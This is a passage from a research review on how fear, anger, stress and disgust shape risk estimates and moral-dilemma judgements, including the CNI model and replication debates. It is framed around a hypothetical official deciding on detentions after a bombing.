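| Ambiguous events | −.05* | −.33 | 0.51 | −0.36 |
| Unambiguous events | −.19 | −.36 | 0.10* | −0.14 |
| Preference for the gamble | .10 | −.03* | 0.42 | −0.08* |

*Not reliably different from zero.

Fear had the predicted relation to optimism for every kind of event, but no detectable relation to the choice between programmes. Anger on its own went with slightly less optimism overall. The relation became positive only when the analysis allowed for fear and happiness, so that between two equally fearful and equally happy people, the angrier one is more optimistic. The adjustment matters because people prone to anger are usually also prone to fear (the two correlate at .54) and less happy. The adjusted result is a fair test of what anger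 itself contributes, but a poor guide to what angry people in general believe, since most of them, like the official, are also frightened.

The results for bad events matter most in a crisis. Lerner and Keltner had found that fear and anger were linked to opposite estimates of how likely both good and bad events were. In the new data, angrier people thought good events such as awards, money and fame were more likely to happen to them, but they also thought bad events were more likely. On this evidence, an angry official would think a second bomb more likely than she would when calm, or at least no less likely.

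The result for bad events also casts some doubt on the finding about ambiguity, which Lu and colleagues count as a success. Four of the seven ambiguous events are good, such as doubling one's income, compared with only seven of the sixteen unambiguous events. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis using their own participants' ratings of certainty and control, which moved three of the original seven ambiguous events out of that category. The result was much the same, but six of the seven events in the new ambiguous set were good. Anger may therefore have predicted optimism about ambiguous events largely because so many of them were good.

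The published abstract reports no support for the framework on risk preference, but only half of the prediction failed. Angrier people did prefer the gamble, but fearful people did not avoid it. The simple correlation for anger was just under .12, which Lu and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Their 2024 manuscript also reports no framing effect, but its averages show one. On a six-point scale, participants' average preference for the gamble was 2.80 when they read about lives saved and 3.61 when they read about deaths. The regression seems to have tested for framing in a hypothetical person who scored zero on every emotion questionnaire, which is below the lowest possible score.

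Lu and colleagues added hope to test the theory further. Appraisal theorists class hope as a pleasant feeling with low certainty and low control, so it should, like fear, make people pessimistic about ambiguous events. Instead, hopeful people were more optimistic, both about ambiguous events and in general. This seems to contradict the framework, but the questionnaire may partly explain the result. It defines hope as a sense that one can find ways to reach one's goals and has the will to pursue them, which sounds much more like high control than low.

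Chambers (2024), the editor who handled the manuscript's peer review, titled his recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, which seems right. The replication also didn't test whether a passing episode of fear or anger changes estimates of risk, so evidence on that must come from other experiments. Lu and colleagues repeated the three studies of dispositional emotion but left out the induction experiment, which they thought would be better run in a controlled laboratory once the associations were established.

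### When fear makes people cautious

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) pooled 136 results from experiments on fear involving 9,544 people. Some studies asked people to estimate risks, such as the chance of being in a car accident. Others asked them to choose between options, such as a certain $10 or an even chance of $20. On average, more fear was correlated with higher estimates of risk and fewer risky choices (r = .22). Results were similar for estimates and choices.

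That average combines experiments with questionnaire studies. In the experiments alone it was about .15, equivalent to a d of 0.3. The relation was stronger among patients with anxiety disorders (.33) than among other people who had completed questionnaires about their fearfulness (.16). It was also stronger when participants could win something real, usually money (.30), than when nothing was at stake (.16). Perhaps people consult their feelings more when a choice has consequences. If so, the typical laboratory study with imaginary outcomes understates fear's effect on real decisions.

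Across 53 comparisons, studies with larger differences in reported fear between groups did not find larger differences in caution. Laboratory findings on mild fear may therefore apply to strong fear better than one would expect, or the fear ratings may be too crude to show the relation. All these studies tested fear unrelated to the risk in question, and fear of the danger itself may work differently.

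The individual results ranged from −.52 to .84, far more widely than chance would explain, and in a few studies frightened people took reliably more risks. In one of these, the risk depended on how another person would behave rather than on a lottery. The official faces partly the same kind of risk, because she has to guess what twelve people will do.

Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) report another exception in *Incidentally elicited multiple, discrete emotions have differential effects on risky behavior*. Their participants looked at pictures meant to arouse one of five emotions, then clicked to inflate a balloon on a screen. Each click earned points, but the balloon could burst at any moment, and they would then lose the points for that round. People who had seen frightening or sad pictures took more risks than people who had seen pictures meant to provoke anger or disgust. Matsumoto and Wilson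 suggest that people who feel a threat or a loss may take risks to recover what they have lost.

This is the opposite of what the framework predicts, but the evidence is weak. The comparison combined frightened and sad participants and was not preregistered. The analysis of the first of the two studies also excluded 75 of the 311 participants because they took more than an hour. The effect disappeared when the task was less uncertain. In Wake and colleagues' data, fear reduced risk taking on the same balloon task by more than the average amount.

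If anger makes people bolder, as the framework holds, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from calm ones. In the meta-analysis, however, the difference was smaller in studies that compared frightened people with angry people (.13) than in studies that compared them with people in a neutral state (.25). The gap between the two figures could be due to chance.

### Does anger make people bolder?

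Experiments that include a calm group are the most useful, because without one, a difference between angry and frightened people could come entirely from the fear. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking in the gain frame*, participants saw photographs of fearful or angry faces before choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble. When the options were worded as gains, participants gambled less than the control group after fearful faces and more after angry ones. But angry faces may well frighten viewers, so the participants who saw them may not have felt angry.

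Two meta-analyses of induced emotion disagree. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers, 2022) pooled 28 experiments. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, it found that anger increased people's preference for risky options, but found no evidence that fear reduced it. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) pooled results from 26 articles about money and found the opposite pattern, with a small effect of fear and, on average, no effect of anger.

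Part of the disagreement may come from who took part in the studies. In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments, pooled the results and found that anger from an unrelated source was more likely to lead to risky decisions among men than among women. If that is generally true, the average effect of anger across a set of studies depends on how many men each study recruited, and a combined average describes neither sex well. The evidence for an effect of fear is stronger than the evidence for an effect of anger, because both Wake and colleagues' much larger collection of studies and the part of the replication that dealt with estimates support it.

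### How large a change, and from what starting point

These results don't give the official a percentage. A rating of 2 on a scale from −4 to 4 means that somebody thinks an event is more likely to happen to her than to other people, but she could put the chance at 4 per cent or at 40. A fairly small effect of fear might raise an estimate from 4 per cent to 4.5 or to 7, and only the second increase would change the decision. To find out which it is, experimenters would have to ask for probabilities, and they did so in very few of the studies described here.

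The ratings give some indication of accuracy. Participants compared themselves with people like themselves, so if everyone judged well, answers above and below zero should roughly cancel out. By this standard, Lu and colleagues' participants were on average 1.28 points too optimistic about bad events. More fearful participants were less optimistic, and so perhaps more accurate. The standard is rough because a few people at high risk raise the average for rare misfortunes, leaving most people with a below-average risk. Fearful people may also have good grounds for expecting trouble. Still, a calm estimate is not necessarily accurate, and fear may sometimes improve it.

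Anger can also change two of the numbers in the official's calculation. Suppose the framework's prediction is right, and anger lowers her estimate of the chance of a second attack from 4 to 3 per cent. Anger also makes people readier to see guilt, as Ask and Pina's students did in the treasurer who kept the club's money. If she becomes surer that the twelve are involved, she may raise her estimate of the chance that detaining them would stop an attack, from 20 to 50 per cent. The expected benefit is then 0.03 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 15, so the policy passes and she would detain the twelve, even though she thinks an attack is less likely than she did when she was calm.

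## How fear, anger and stress change choices in moral dilemmas

The official's calculation treated each wrongful detention as a harm that a large enough benefit could outweigh. But many people believe that some acts that harm innocent people are wrong even when they would save lives, and the official may believe this too. Fear, anger or stress could then change her decision without changing her estimate of the danger. She might give a rule against such acts more or less weight, care more or less about the number of lives at stake, or become less willing to act.

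Psychologists study these possibilities with sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Psychologists call sacrificing the one person "utilitarian", after the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. They call refusing to do so "deontological", after the view that moral rules can forbid an act whatever its results. These labels describe only the answers, so someone who gives a utilitarian answer need not be a utilitarian.

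### Greene's dual-process theory

Diverting the trolley and pushing the man would save and kill the same numbers of people, but people judge the two actions very differently. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Cummins and Cummins, 2012), 80 per cent of the students given unlimited time to decide approved of diverting the trolley, and 15 per cent approved of pushing the man. A study in 45 countries found more support for diverting the trolley in every country, according to the review *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024).

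The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process theory. On his account, the idea of harming someone sets off an automatic emotional reaction, which inclines people to refuse. Weighing one life against five takes slower, controlled thought, which inclines them to accept. Pushing a man by hand provokes a stronger emotional reaction than pulling a lever, so more people refuse to do it.

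If this is right, anything that strengthens the emotional reaction or interferes with controlled thought should lead to more refusals. Stress might do both, since it can also disrupt the working memory people need to weigh costs and benefits. A frightened official should therefore be less willing to sacrifice a few people for the sake of many. This is the opposite of the common worry that frightened officials will sacrifice individuals to public safety in a crisis.

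### The first stress experiments

Youssef and colleagues tested the effect of stress in 2012. They had participants give a speech and do arithmetic in front of a committee (the Trier Social Stress Test), then presented them with moral dilemmas. Stressed participants gave fewer utilitarian answers than the control group, but only in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge, where the person deciding kills someone directly. Participants with a stronger hormonal response to the stress also gave fewer utilitarian answers.

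Starcke, Ludwig and Brand (2012), in *Anticipatory stress interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, tried to reproduce the finding with a different source of stress. They randomly assigned 50 German students to two groups of 25. They told one group that, after some tests, each student would have to give a speech about their own cognitive abilities to two psychologists, and they put a camera on the desk. The control group thought about their last holiday. The stressed students' average heart rate rose from 77 to 95 beats a minute, while the control group's hardly changed. The stressed students also reported more anxiety, so their stress involved something close to fear.

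All the students then answered 20 dilemmas with no time limit. With one student excluded, the stressed group gave utilitarian answers 41.9 per cent of the time and the control group 50.4 per cent. The difference is fewer than two dilemmas out of 20 (d of about 0.6). With so few students, the true difference could be from almost nothing to about 17 percentage points. Students whose heart rate rose more also gave fewer utilitarian answers (r = −.42), though this correlation partly reflects the difference between the two groups.

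Unlike Youssef's participants, the stressed students gave fewer utilitarian answers in both personal and impersonal dilemmas. They also took longer to answer, 7.1 seconds on average against 5.3. If stress had simply left them with their first emotional reaction, they might have answered faster. Starcke and colleagues considered whether the students had slowed down because they expected to justify their answers in the speech. But in a follow-up study with 64 people, those who expected to explain their answers did not take longer or choose differently.

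*Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* (2022) also reports that waiting for a stressful event made people more deontological, and attributes part of the effect to how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. The direction of the effect is the same across these experiments, but the dilemmas it applies to differ. It is also not clear that fewer utilitarian answers mean less concern for consequences.

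### Why a refusal is hard to interpret

One of two confounds that Gawronski and Ng identify in the standard dilemmas is that nobody can choose the better outcome without breaking the rule against harm. A fall in utilitarian answers could therefore mean that people care less about outcomes or that they care more about the rule. Comparisons between people have the same problem. For example, people with strong psychopathic traits give more utilitarian answers than others, but it seems unlikely that they care more about the greater good.

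In standard moral dilemmas, the utilitarian answer is nearly always to act and the deontological answer is to do nothing, so someone who simply prefers inaction will look principled. Gawronski and Ng show this with a modified footbridge dilemma. The man is already falling off the bridge, and his death will stop the trolley, but you could save him by grabbing his arm. Now the deontological answer is to act and the utilitarian answer is to do nothing. A person who follows deontological rules will not push the man in the original dilemma but will grab his arm in this one, whereas a person who prefers inaction will do neither.

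Cummins and Cummins found that students who had only a few seconds to answer gave fewer utilitarian answers. To check whether hurried people simply say "no", the researchers asked some participants in a second experiment whether it would be appropriate to refuse to act. "No" was now the utilitarian answer, and time pressure still reduced utilitarian answers. This rules out a habit of saying "no". But the utilitarian option required action under both wordings, so a preference for doing nothing would produce the same result.

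### The CNI model

Gawronski and his colleagues developed the CNI model in 2017 to separate three influences on choices in moral dilemmas. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and general preference for inaction over action (I), each as a number between 0 and 1.

The estimates require four versions of every dilemma. In one set, the reader is the director of a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign student with an immune deficiency has caught a contagious virus. The researchers vary what the director could do and how dangerous the virus is to other people. The last column shows the probability that a person will choose to act, calculated with the equations in *CAN Algorithm* (Liu and Liao, 2021).

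| Possible act | Effect of the virus on others | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Give the student a medicine that stops the virus from spreading but will kill her | Deadly to old people and children | C + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) |
| The same | Stomach cramps | (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) |
| Take her out of quarantine for treatment she needs to survive, at the risk of spreading the virus | Stomach cramps | C + (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) |
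| The same | Deadly to old people and children | (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) |

A norm forbids acting in the first two versions, because acting would kill the student, and prescribes it in the last two, because it would save her. Acting would do more good than harm in the first and third. Only the first version is structured like an ordinary trolley dilemma.

In the model, a person's answer follows the consequences with probability C, meaning that she acts if the benefits exceed the costs and otherwise does not. If the consequences don't settle her answer, which happens with probability 1−C, it follows the norm with probability N. If neither settles it, she does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1−I. The probability of acting for neither reason, (1−C)(1−N)(1−I), therefore appears in all four equations. The model adds C where the benefits exceed the costs, and (1−C)N where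 a norm prescribes the act. An I above 0.5 means a preference for inaction, and an I below 0.5 a preference for action.

Suppose that C is 0.2, N is 0.4 and I is 0.5. The shared term is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24. If stress raises I to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the term falls to 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.192, so the probability of acting drops by 0.048 in all four versions. The next table shows the percentage of people who would act, comparing this change with two others chosen to have the same effect on the trolley-type dilemma.

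| Version | Before | C falls to 0.13 | N rises to 0.52 | I rises to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, benefits exceed costs | 44 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Norm forbids the act, costs exceed benefits | 24 | 26 | 19 | 19 |
| Norm prescribes the act, benefits exceed costs | 76 | 74 | 81 | 71 |
| Norm prescribes the act, costs exceed benefits | 56 | 61 | 61 | 51 |

In the last column, concern for consequences (C) is 0.2 both before and after stress. A researcher who used only trolley-type dilemmas would see only the first row, a fall from 44 to 39 per cent, and might wrongly conclude that stress had weakened this concern. The other rows help to distinguish the two explanations, because only a stronger preference for inaction makes people less likely to act in every version, including the one where acting saves the student and the worst risk to anyone else is stomach cramps.

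Liu and Liao object that the model puts consequences first, norms second and inaction last, as if people considered them in that order. Someone who thought this way would never feel torn between a rule and an outcome. They propose calculating all three quantities side by side from simple differences in people's answers between the versions. Gawronski and Ng reply that the model describes patterns in those answers, whatever thinking produced them. They also report that putting norms first did not change any of the original experiments' results. Liu and Liao reached almost the same statistical conclusions when they reanalysed those experiments by their own method, so the dispute makes little difference to the findings on emotion.

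Baron and Goodwin, two other critics, point out that participants often disagree with the researchers about which outcome is better or what the norm requires. They also note that the model depends on what they call "perverse" answers, such as leaving the student to die when saving her would risk only stomach cramps for others. Careless participants would give some of these answers. But answering at random means acting half the time in every version, which gives an I of exactly 0.5, so carelessness alone can't raise I above that.

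The low reliability of I is a bigger problem for research on emotion. When people answered the dilemmas twice, a month apart, their two scores correlated at .81 for C and .84 for N, but only .41 for I. Small studies may therefore miss real changes in I and exaggerate the changes they do detect.

### Anger, fear and acute stress

In two experiments with 120 American students each, Gawronski and his colleagues played music meant to make some participants angry while they judged the dilemmas. The music had no reliable effect on C, N or I. Even together, the two experiments could easily have missed a small effect, and music may be a weak way to make people angry. There is also reason to expect little change, because the experiments on blame suggest that anger makes people see guilt and want to punish it, and the student in the hospital has done nothing wrong. But an angry official may not regard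 the man who lent the van as innocent.

Other emotions did affect sensitivity to norms. Listening to happy music or writing about envy reduced it, while writing about guilt increased it. So not all unpleasant feelings make people more deontological.

The clearest test of fear is the second study in *Effects of Sadness and Fear on Moral Judgments in Public Emergency Events* (Zheng, Qin and Zhao, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 128 people at Wuhan University to watch either surveillance footage of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake or a news report about Covid-19 cases. Participants then judged 24 dilemmas while listening to music, which was unsettling for the earthquake group and neutral for the news group. On a scale from 1 to 7, the earthquake group reported more fear than the news group (3.85 against 1.90), but the groups did not differ reliably in anger, sadness or happiness.

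| Estimate | Fear | Control |
|---|---|---|
| C | .30 | .27 |
| N | .20 | .15 |
| I | .58 | .48 |

Only the difference in I was reliable. The published p-value of .008 doesn't match the accompanying test statistic, which implies a value below .001, but the difference is significant either way. With these estimates, the equations predict that about 59 per cent of the control group and 54 per cent of the frightened group would act in a trolley-type dilemma. Although C was slightly higher in the frightened group, researchers running an ordinary trolley study might have concluded that fear makes people care less about consequences.

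The two groups' videos also covered different subjects. News of an epidemic might affect how people judge a dilemma about a contagious student, whether or not they are afraid. The first study in the same paper makes this explanation less likely. Its 130 participants watched either a sad report about the same earthquake or the Covid-19 news, and I was .48 in both groups, so the subject of an earthquake is not enough to raise I. Sadness instead raised C from .31 to .42, although sad music had no such effect in Gawronski's experiments. Zheng and colleagues attribute this difference to the stronger emotions that a real disaster arouses. That is possible, but the findings conflict and remain unsettled.

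A study of 78 Chinese students used the same speech and arithmetic tasks as Youssef's experiment and found that acute stress raised both I (the preference for inaction) and N (sensitivity to moral norms). Both changes reduce utilitarian answers to an ordinary trolley dilemma, so they could explain the earlier stress results without any loss of concern for consequences. A separate study of 197 Chinese students linked long-term stress to a higher I but not to a higher N. The link between stress and a preference for inaction therefore has some support from a second study, but the evidence that stress increases sensitivity to norms comes from a single small one.

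### Do people's feelings predict their answers?

According to the dual-process theory, people refuse to sacrifice someone because of how the idea makes them feel. If so, those who react most strongly should be the least willing to approve of the sacrifice. Horne and Powell (2016) tested this in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* by asking participants to rate their emotions before and after reading a dilemma, and then to judge the act on a six-point scale.

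Horne and Powell first found a flaw in the dilemmas that Greene and many later researchers had used. The personal dilemmas described more harm in more gruesome detail than the impersonal ones, so the strong feelings they aroused might have come from the descriptions. They therefore wrote matched pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, an astronaut has to die so that a fire-safety system can save a space station. Participants read either that they could push him back into the burning module or that they could seal the door with a switch.

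Reading any of these dilemmas made the 616 participants feel worse, but how much worse they felt hardly predicted their judgements. A larger rise in hostility, a scale that includes anger and disgust, went with slightly less approval (r = −.11). Changes on a broader scale that includes fear were not reliably related to approval (−.03). Participants' sex predicted their judgements better than any of the emotion scales (−.18). Participants approved less of personal acts than of impersonal ones, but changes in hostility accounted for only about 4 per cent of that gap.

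The emotions were mild, and participants spent about a minute rating them before giving a judgement, so some of the feeling may have faded. The correlations also can't show how making participants much angrier or more afraid would affect their judgements. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the strength of a person's feelings largely determines her answer.

In *Moral judgement under induced anxiety*, Cheng, Wu and Cui (2025) tested 36 students at Shenzhen University. In some blocks, the students knew they might receive painful electric shocks, and in others they knew they were safe. They read short sentences about people who did something moral or immoral, and sometimes rated how they felt about the act, from 1 (extremely unpleasant) to 9 (extremely pleasant). These ratings measured feeling rather than moral judgement. Immoral acts averaged 2.66 under threat and 2.16 in safety,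 so they seemed less unpleasant when the students were anxious. Ratings of moral acts hardly changed.

Cheng and colleagues interpret this as reduced sensitivity to immoral acts. They also found that a brain response linked to processing meaning differed between moral and immoral sentences when participants were safe, but not when they were under threat. However, they did not ask participants whether the acts were wrong. A student waiting for a painful shock may find a sentence about a stranger's bad behaviour less unpleasant by comparison, or pay it less attention, yet still condemn the behaviour just as firmly. The result is about what people feel under threat, and it is not evidence that frightened people become more tolerant of wrongdoing.

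### Haste and reflection

The other half of the dual-process theory is that utilitarian answers depend on controlled thought. If so, people who are rushed or distracted should give fewer of them. In one of Greene's own experiments, described in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), participants read dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed down utilitarian answers, as the theory predicts, but Starcke and colleagues note that it did not make them less common.

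Later experiments gave mixed results. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) describes several in which memorising dots or digits reduced utilitarian answers, but calls the question unresolved. Cummins and Cummins found fewer utilitarian answers under time pressure, but other results in the same paper contradicted the theory. People answered faster when dilemmas broke more of the rules Greene had identified, although these dilemmas should have caused more inner conflict and taken longer to answer. Looking at pleasant photographs beforehand made deontological answers more common, although it should have dampened the emotional reaction.

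The largest single comparison here found no effect of haste. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues had 543 people answer dilemmas under time pressure and 559 answer after a delay. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers in 48.6 per cent of the dilemmas and the delayed group in 45.3 per cent, a difference that was not reliable and ran against the theory's prediction. A memory task given to some of another 311 people also made no reliable difference.

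Taken together, the published experiments do not establish an effect on choices in moral dilemmas. In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) pooled 68 results from 14,003 participants. Experimenters had distracted people, rushed them, tired their self-control with a demanding task, or prompted them to rely on intuition or reasoning. The average effect was in the direction that Greene's theory predicts but was not statistically significant. It was also not significant for personal dilemmas, where the theory predicts the clearest effect, or in the smaller set of studies that measured utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately.

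The CNI model can detect changes that might cancel each other out and leave an average close to zero. Gawronski and Ng pooled studies that used the model, including both experiments that interfered with thinking and questionnaires about people's habits of thought. More reflection went with slightly greater sensitivity to consequences (r = .08) and to norms (r = .12). Reflection had no overall relation to the preference for inaction, although an extra mental task increased that preference in two experiments with 194 people each.

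In a trolley-type dilemma, greater sensitivity to consequences makes people more willing to sacrifice someone, and greater sensitivity to norms makes them less willing. These opposing effects would help to explain why studies of haste so often find nothing. The dual-process theory attributes respect for rules to automatic emotion, so it doesn't explain why thinking would increase that respect. In three further experiments, people who thought about reasons for their choice became more sensitive to norms, however long they took, while people who thought about their intuitions did not. After an hour of reflection, the official might therefore just as easily give more weight to the detainees' rights as to the lives at stake, depending on what she thinks about. The correlations are so small, though, that the hour would probably change little on average.

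### From a written dilemma to an emergency

The fear and stress experiments that used the CNI model asked people for moral judgements, but an official in a crisis has to decide what to do. In Gawronski and Ng's pooled data, people were less sensitive to norms when asked whether they would perform an act than when asked whether it was acceptable (r = −.15), and more inclined to do nothing (r = .22). These differences have opposite effects on choices in a trolley-type dilemma, so traditional studies often missed them. If fear strengthens the preference for inaction, it may add to a preference that is already stronger when people decide what to do.

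Most dilemmas also present outcomes as certain, but outcomes in an emergency seldom are. In four preregistered experiments with 1,100 British participants, people became less sensitive to consequences when the dilemma described what "might" happen instead of what "will" happen, even though nothing was done to frighten them. Of all the influences studied with the model, uncertainty had by far the largest effect on this sensitivity (C). The change may also be sensible, since an uncertain benefit is worth less than a certain one. An official who gives less weight to consequences during an attack may therefore be responding to poor information rather than fear.

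A written dilemma fixes the outcomes, so fear cannot affect estimates of the danger. In an emergency, fear could make the official think a second attack more likely, which favours detaining the twelve, but also make her more reluctant to give an order that harms them. No experiment described here measures both effects together, so none can show which would be stronger.

The results of a preference for inaction would also depend on what has already happened. An official who does nothing leaves the twelve free if they are at home, but keeps them in their cells if the police have already arrested them and she has to sign an order for their release. Gawronski and Ng distinguish a dislike of acting from inertia, the reluctance to interfere with whatever is already under way. In most dilemmas, doing nothing also leaves things as they are, so the higher I that Zheng and colleagues found among frightened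 people could reflect either one. If the detention lapsed unless the official signed a new order every few hours, a dislike of acting would favour release, while inertia would favour signing again and keeping the twelve in their cells.

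## How far feelings carry over to unrelated judgements

Most of the experiments described so far made people angry or afraid about one thing and then asked them to judge another. Ask and Pina's students imagined an unfair employer before they judged a club treasurer, and Zheng and colleagues' participants watched an earthquake before they read about a contagious student. The official, by contrast, has to make a decision about the same bombing that frightens and angers her. The laboratory results are a good guide to her behaviour only if feelings do carry over from one matter to another and emotion about the case itself has similar effects.

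### Why a feeling might carry over

Suppose the official is still angry with her landlord when she opens the file on the man who lent the van. According to the theory of feelings as information, people often judge something by how they feel while they think about it. She feels bad as she reads, mistakes this for a reaction to the man, and judges his behaviour more harshly than she otherwise would. If the theory is right, she should correct herself once she notices where the feeling came from. A feeling with an obvious source should therefore affect her judgement less than one with a subtle source, and any unpleasant feeling that she could mistake for disapproval should make her harsher.

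The appraisal-tendency framework explains the effect differently. The quarrel with her landlord has made her readier to blame other people for what goes wrong, and this affects how she reads the file. On this account, fear and sadness should have different effects from anger, and anger should also change judgements unrelated to blame, such as her estimate of the chance of a flood. Reminding her of the landlord might not help, because she is not using her feeling as evidence.

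Her anger may also carry over because a goal is still unmet. She wants the landlord to answer for what he did, and until he does, she is ready to punish whoever comes next. If so, an apology should end the effect even if she is still cross. Similarly, Goldberg and colleagues found that anger at an attacker predicted harshness towards other people only when the attacker had escaped punishment. This result does not decide between the two accounts, because Lerner and Keltner also expect an emotion to lose its influence once people have dealt with the problem behind it. The accounts make different predictions about the flood, because a lingering sense of control would give her a reason to be optimistic about it, but an unmet wish to punish would not.

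In Ask and Pina's study, sad students chose the same average punishment as calm ones. This counts against the simplest version of the feelings-as-information theory, in which any bad mood would make people punish more harshly, but people may be unlikely to mistake sadness for disapproval.

### Disgust and moral condemnation

Psychologists have tested carry-over to moral judgement most often with disgust. Anger usually includes the thought that somebody has done wrong, so an effect of anger on blame might come from that thought rather than from the feeling. A rotten smell can disgust people when nobody has done anything wrong, which makes it easier to test the effect of the feeling itself. Experimenters have sprayed a foul odour, seated people at a dirty desk, or shown them a film of a man searching a filthy toilet, and then asked them how wrong unrelated acts were.

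*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) pooled 50 such experiments, 19 of them unpublished. Positive numbers in the table mean disgusted people judged more harshly.

| Experiments | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| 31 published | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| 19 unpublished | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

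An effect of 0.11 accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's moral judgements. An experimenter would need roughly 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, but each of these experiments had, on average, about 100 participants in total.

The last row shows the average after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish results that show an effect more readily than results that don't. Without this bias, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. The small published studies mostly came out high, so Landy and Goodwin used trim and fill, a procedure that added ten hypothetical studies on the low side and recalculated the average. The correction is partly guesswork, since small studies can also come out high because their methods were stronger. But the unpublished experiments,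 which were actually run, also averaged close to zero.

Landy and Goodwin regard even 0.11 as an upper limit. People at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who put them there, and people who watch the film may disapprove of the man in it, so some of the effect could come from annoyance or disapproval. Landy and Goodwin also found a slightly larger effect, 0.21, on judgements of acts that nobody would normally condemn. That figure comes from only 13 experiments, and the unpublished ones again showed no reliable effect.

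Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, the psychologists behind several of the best-known experiments, disagreed. In *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings*, they argued that the data supported them and that Landy and Goodwin had drawn the wrong conclusions. Landy and Goodwin (2015) stood by their interpretation in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*. One pattern in the data did favour Schnall, Haidt and colleagues. Disgusting tastes and smells had an effect of about 0.37, while remembered or imagined disgust had almost none.

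The most striking taste experiment had only 54 usable participants. Those who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged wrongdoing far more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09) or fruit punch (d = 1.22). Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants, who rated six acts, such as a politician taking bribes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rated the tonic 5.84 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.36 for water. But the average moral rating was 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. The reported statistics imply a d of about 0.10 compared with water and −0.05 compared with fruit punch, neither reliably different from zero.

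A more sensitive analysis did find harsher judgements after the tonic than after water. Among participants who had no idea what the study was about, the difference was 4.5 points. The feelings-as-information theory would predict this, because people who suspect that a drink is meant to influence them can allow for it. But fruit punch raised this group's ratings by almost as much, so disgust is an unlikely explanation.

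The idea that people discount a feeling when its source is obvious also fits poorly with the earlier results. In a pilot study, people who put their arms into a disgusting goo did not judge others more harshly. The experimenters suggested that the goo was so obviously the cause of the disgust that participants allowed for it. Landy and Goodwin point out that a bitter tonic is just as obvious a source, yet the original drink experiment produced one of the largest effects in their collection.

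Some null results show only that the task failed to produce the intended emotion. In *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023) asked 498 people in Japan to write about either a disgusting experience or an ordinary day at home. They calculated an effect size of d = 0.88 from the published data of an earlier Japanese experiment that used this task. In their own study, the two groups hardly differed in their moral judgements or in the disgust they reported. Matsuo and colleagues asked about disgust only after the moral judgements, so it may have faded by then. Experimenters often use the same kind of writing task to produce anger and fear.

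### What follows for anger and fear

These results weaken the claim that an unpleasant feeling is enough to make people condemn others. Anger could still have an effect, because an angry person comes to a new case ready to blame as well as feeling bad. Both the appraisal account and the unmet-goal account predict that anger can have an effect where disgust has none.

Some experiments fit this prediction. In one that Landy and Goodwin describe, people who heard an irritating noise became angry and judged harm and unfairness more severely, but not offences against purity, such as sexual taboos. Others, who heard someone vomiting, judged only purity offences more severely. *The Joint Contribution of Activation and Inhibition in Moderating Carryover Effects* reports that angered participants judged a person in an unrelated situation more negatively, and that the effect depended on how they attended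 to anger-related cues. But in another experiment in Landy and Goodwin's review, several arousing emotions had much the same effect as disgust.

The disgust experiments are also a reason for caution about anger. In a single study, Ask and Pina found that anger affected punishment by about half a standard deviation. The original bitter-drink study reported an effect twice as large, and the estimate fell by about 90% when many laboratories repeated it. Repeating the anger study in as many laboratories would be more informative than running another small variation on it.

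People's anger at an act matches their moral judgement of it more closely than their disgust does. Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015), in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, asked 400 people to read one of 40 short stories, rate their emotions and judge how good or bad the main character's act was. Harsher judgements correlated with anger (r = .53) and disgust (.46), but only slightly with fear (.15). After anger was controlled for, the figures fell to .22 for disgust and .06 for fear. Some of the link with disgust may come from how people use the word, since Piazza et al. (2017) note that people use "disgust" about moral wrongs much as they use "anger" or "outrage".

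The emotions in Kayyal and colleagues' study were integral, meaning that the act being judged caused them, so people may have felt angry because they had already judged the act wrong. The weak result for fear is still informative. A frightened person has less reason than an angry one to treat her feeling as a sign that somebody behaved badly, so fear seems more likely to affect her moral decisions by changing her estimate of the danger. The disgust experiments did not test this possibility.

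### When the emotion is about the danger itself

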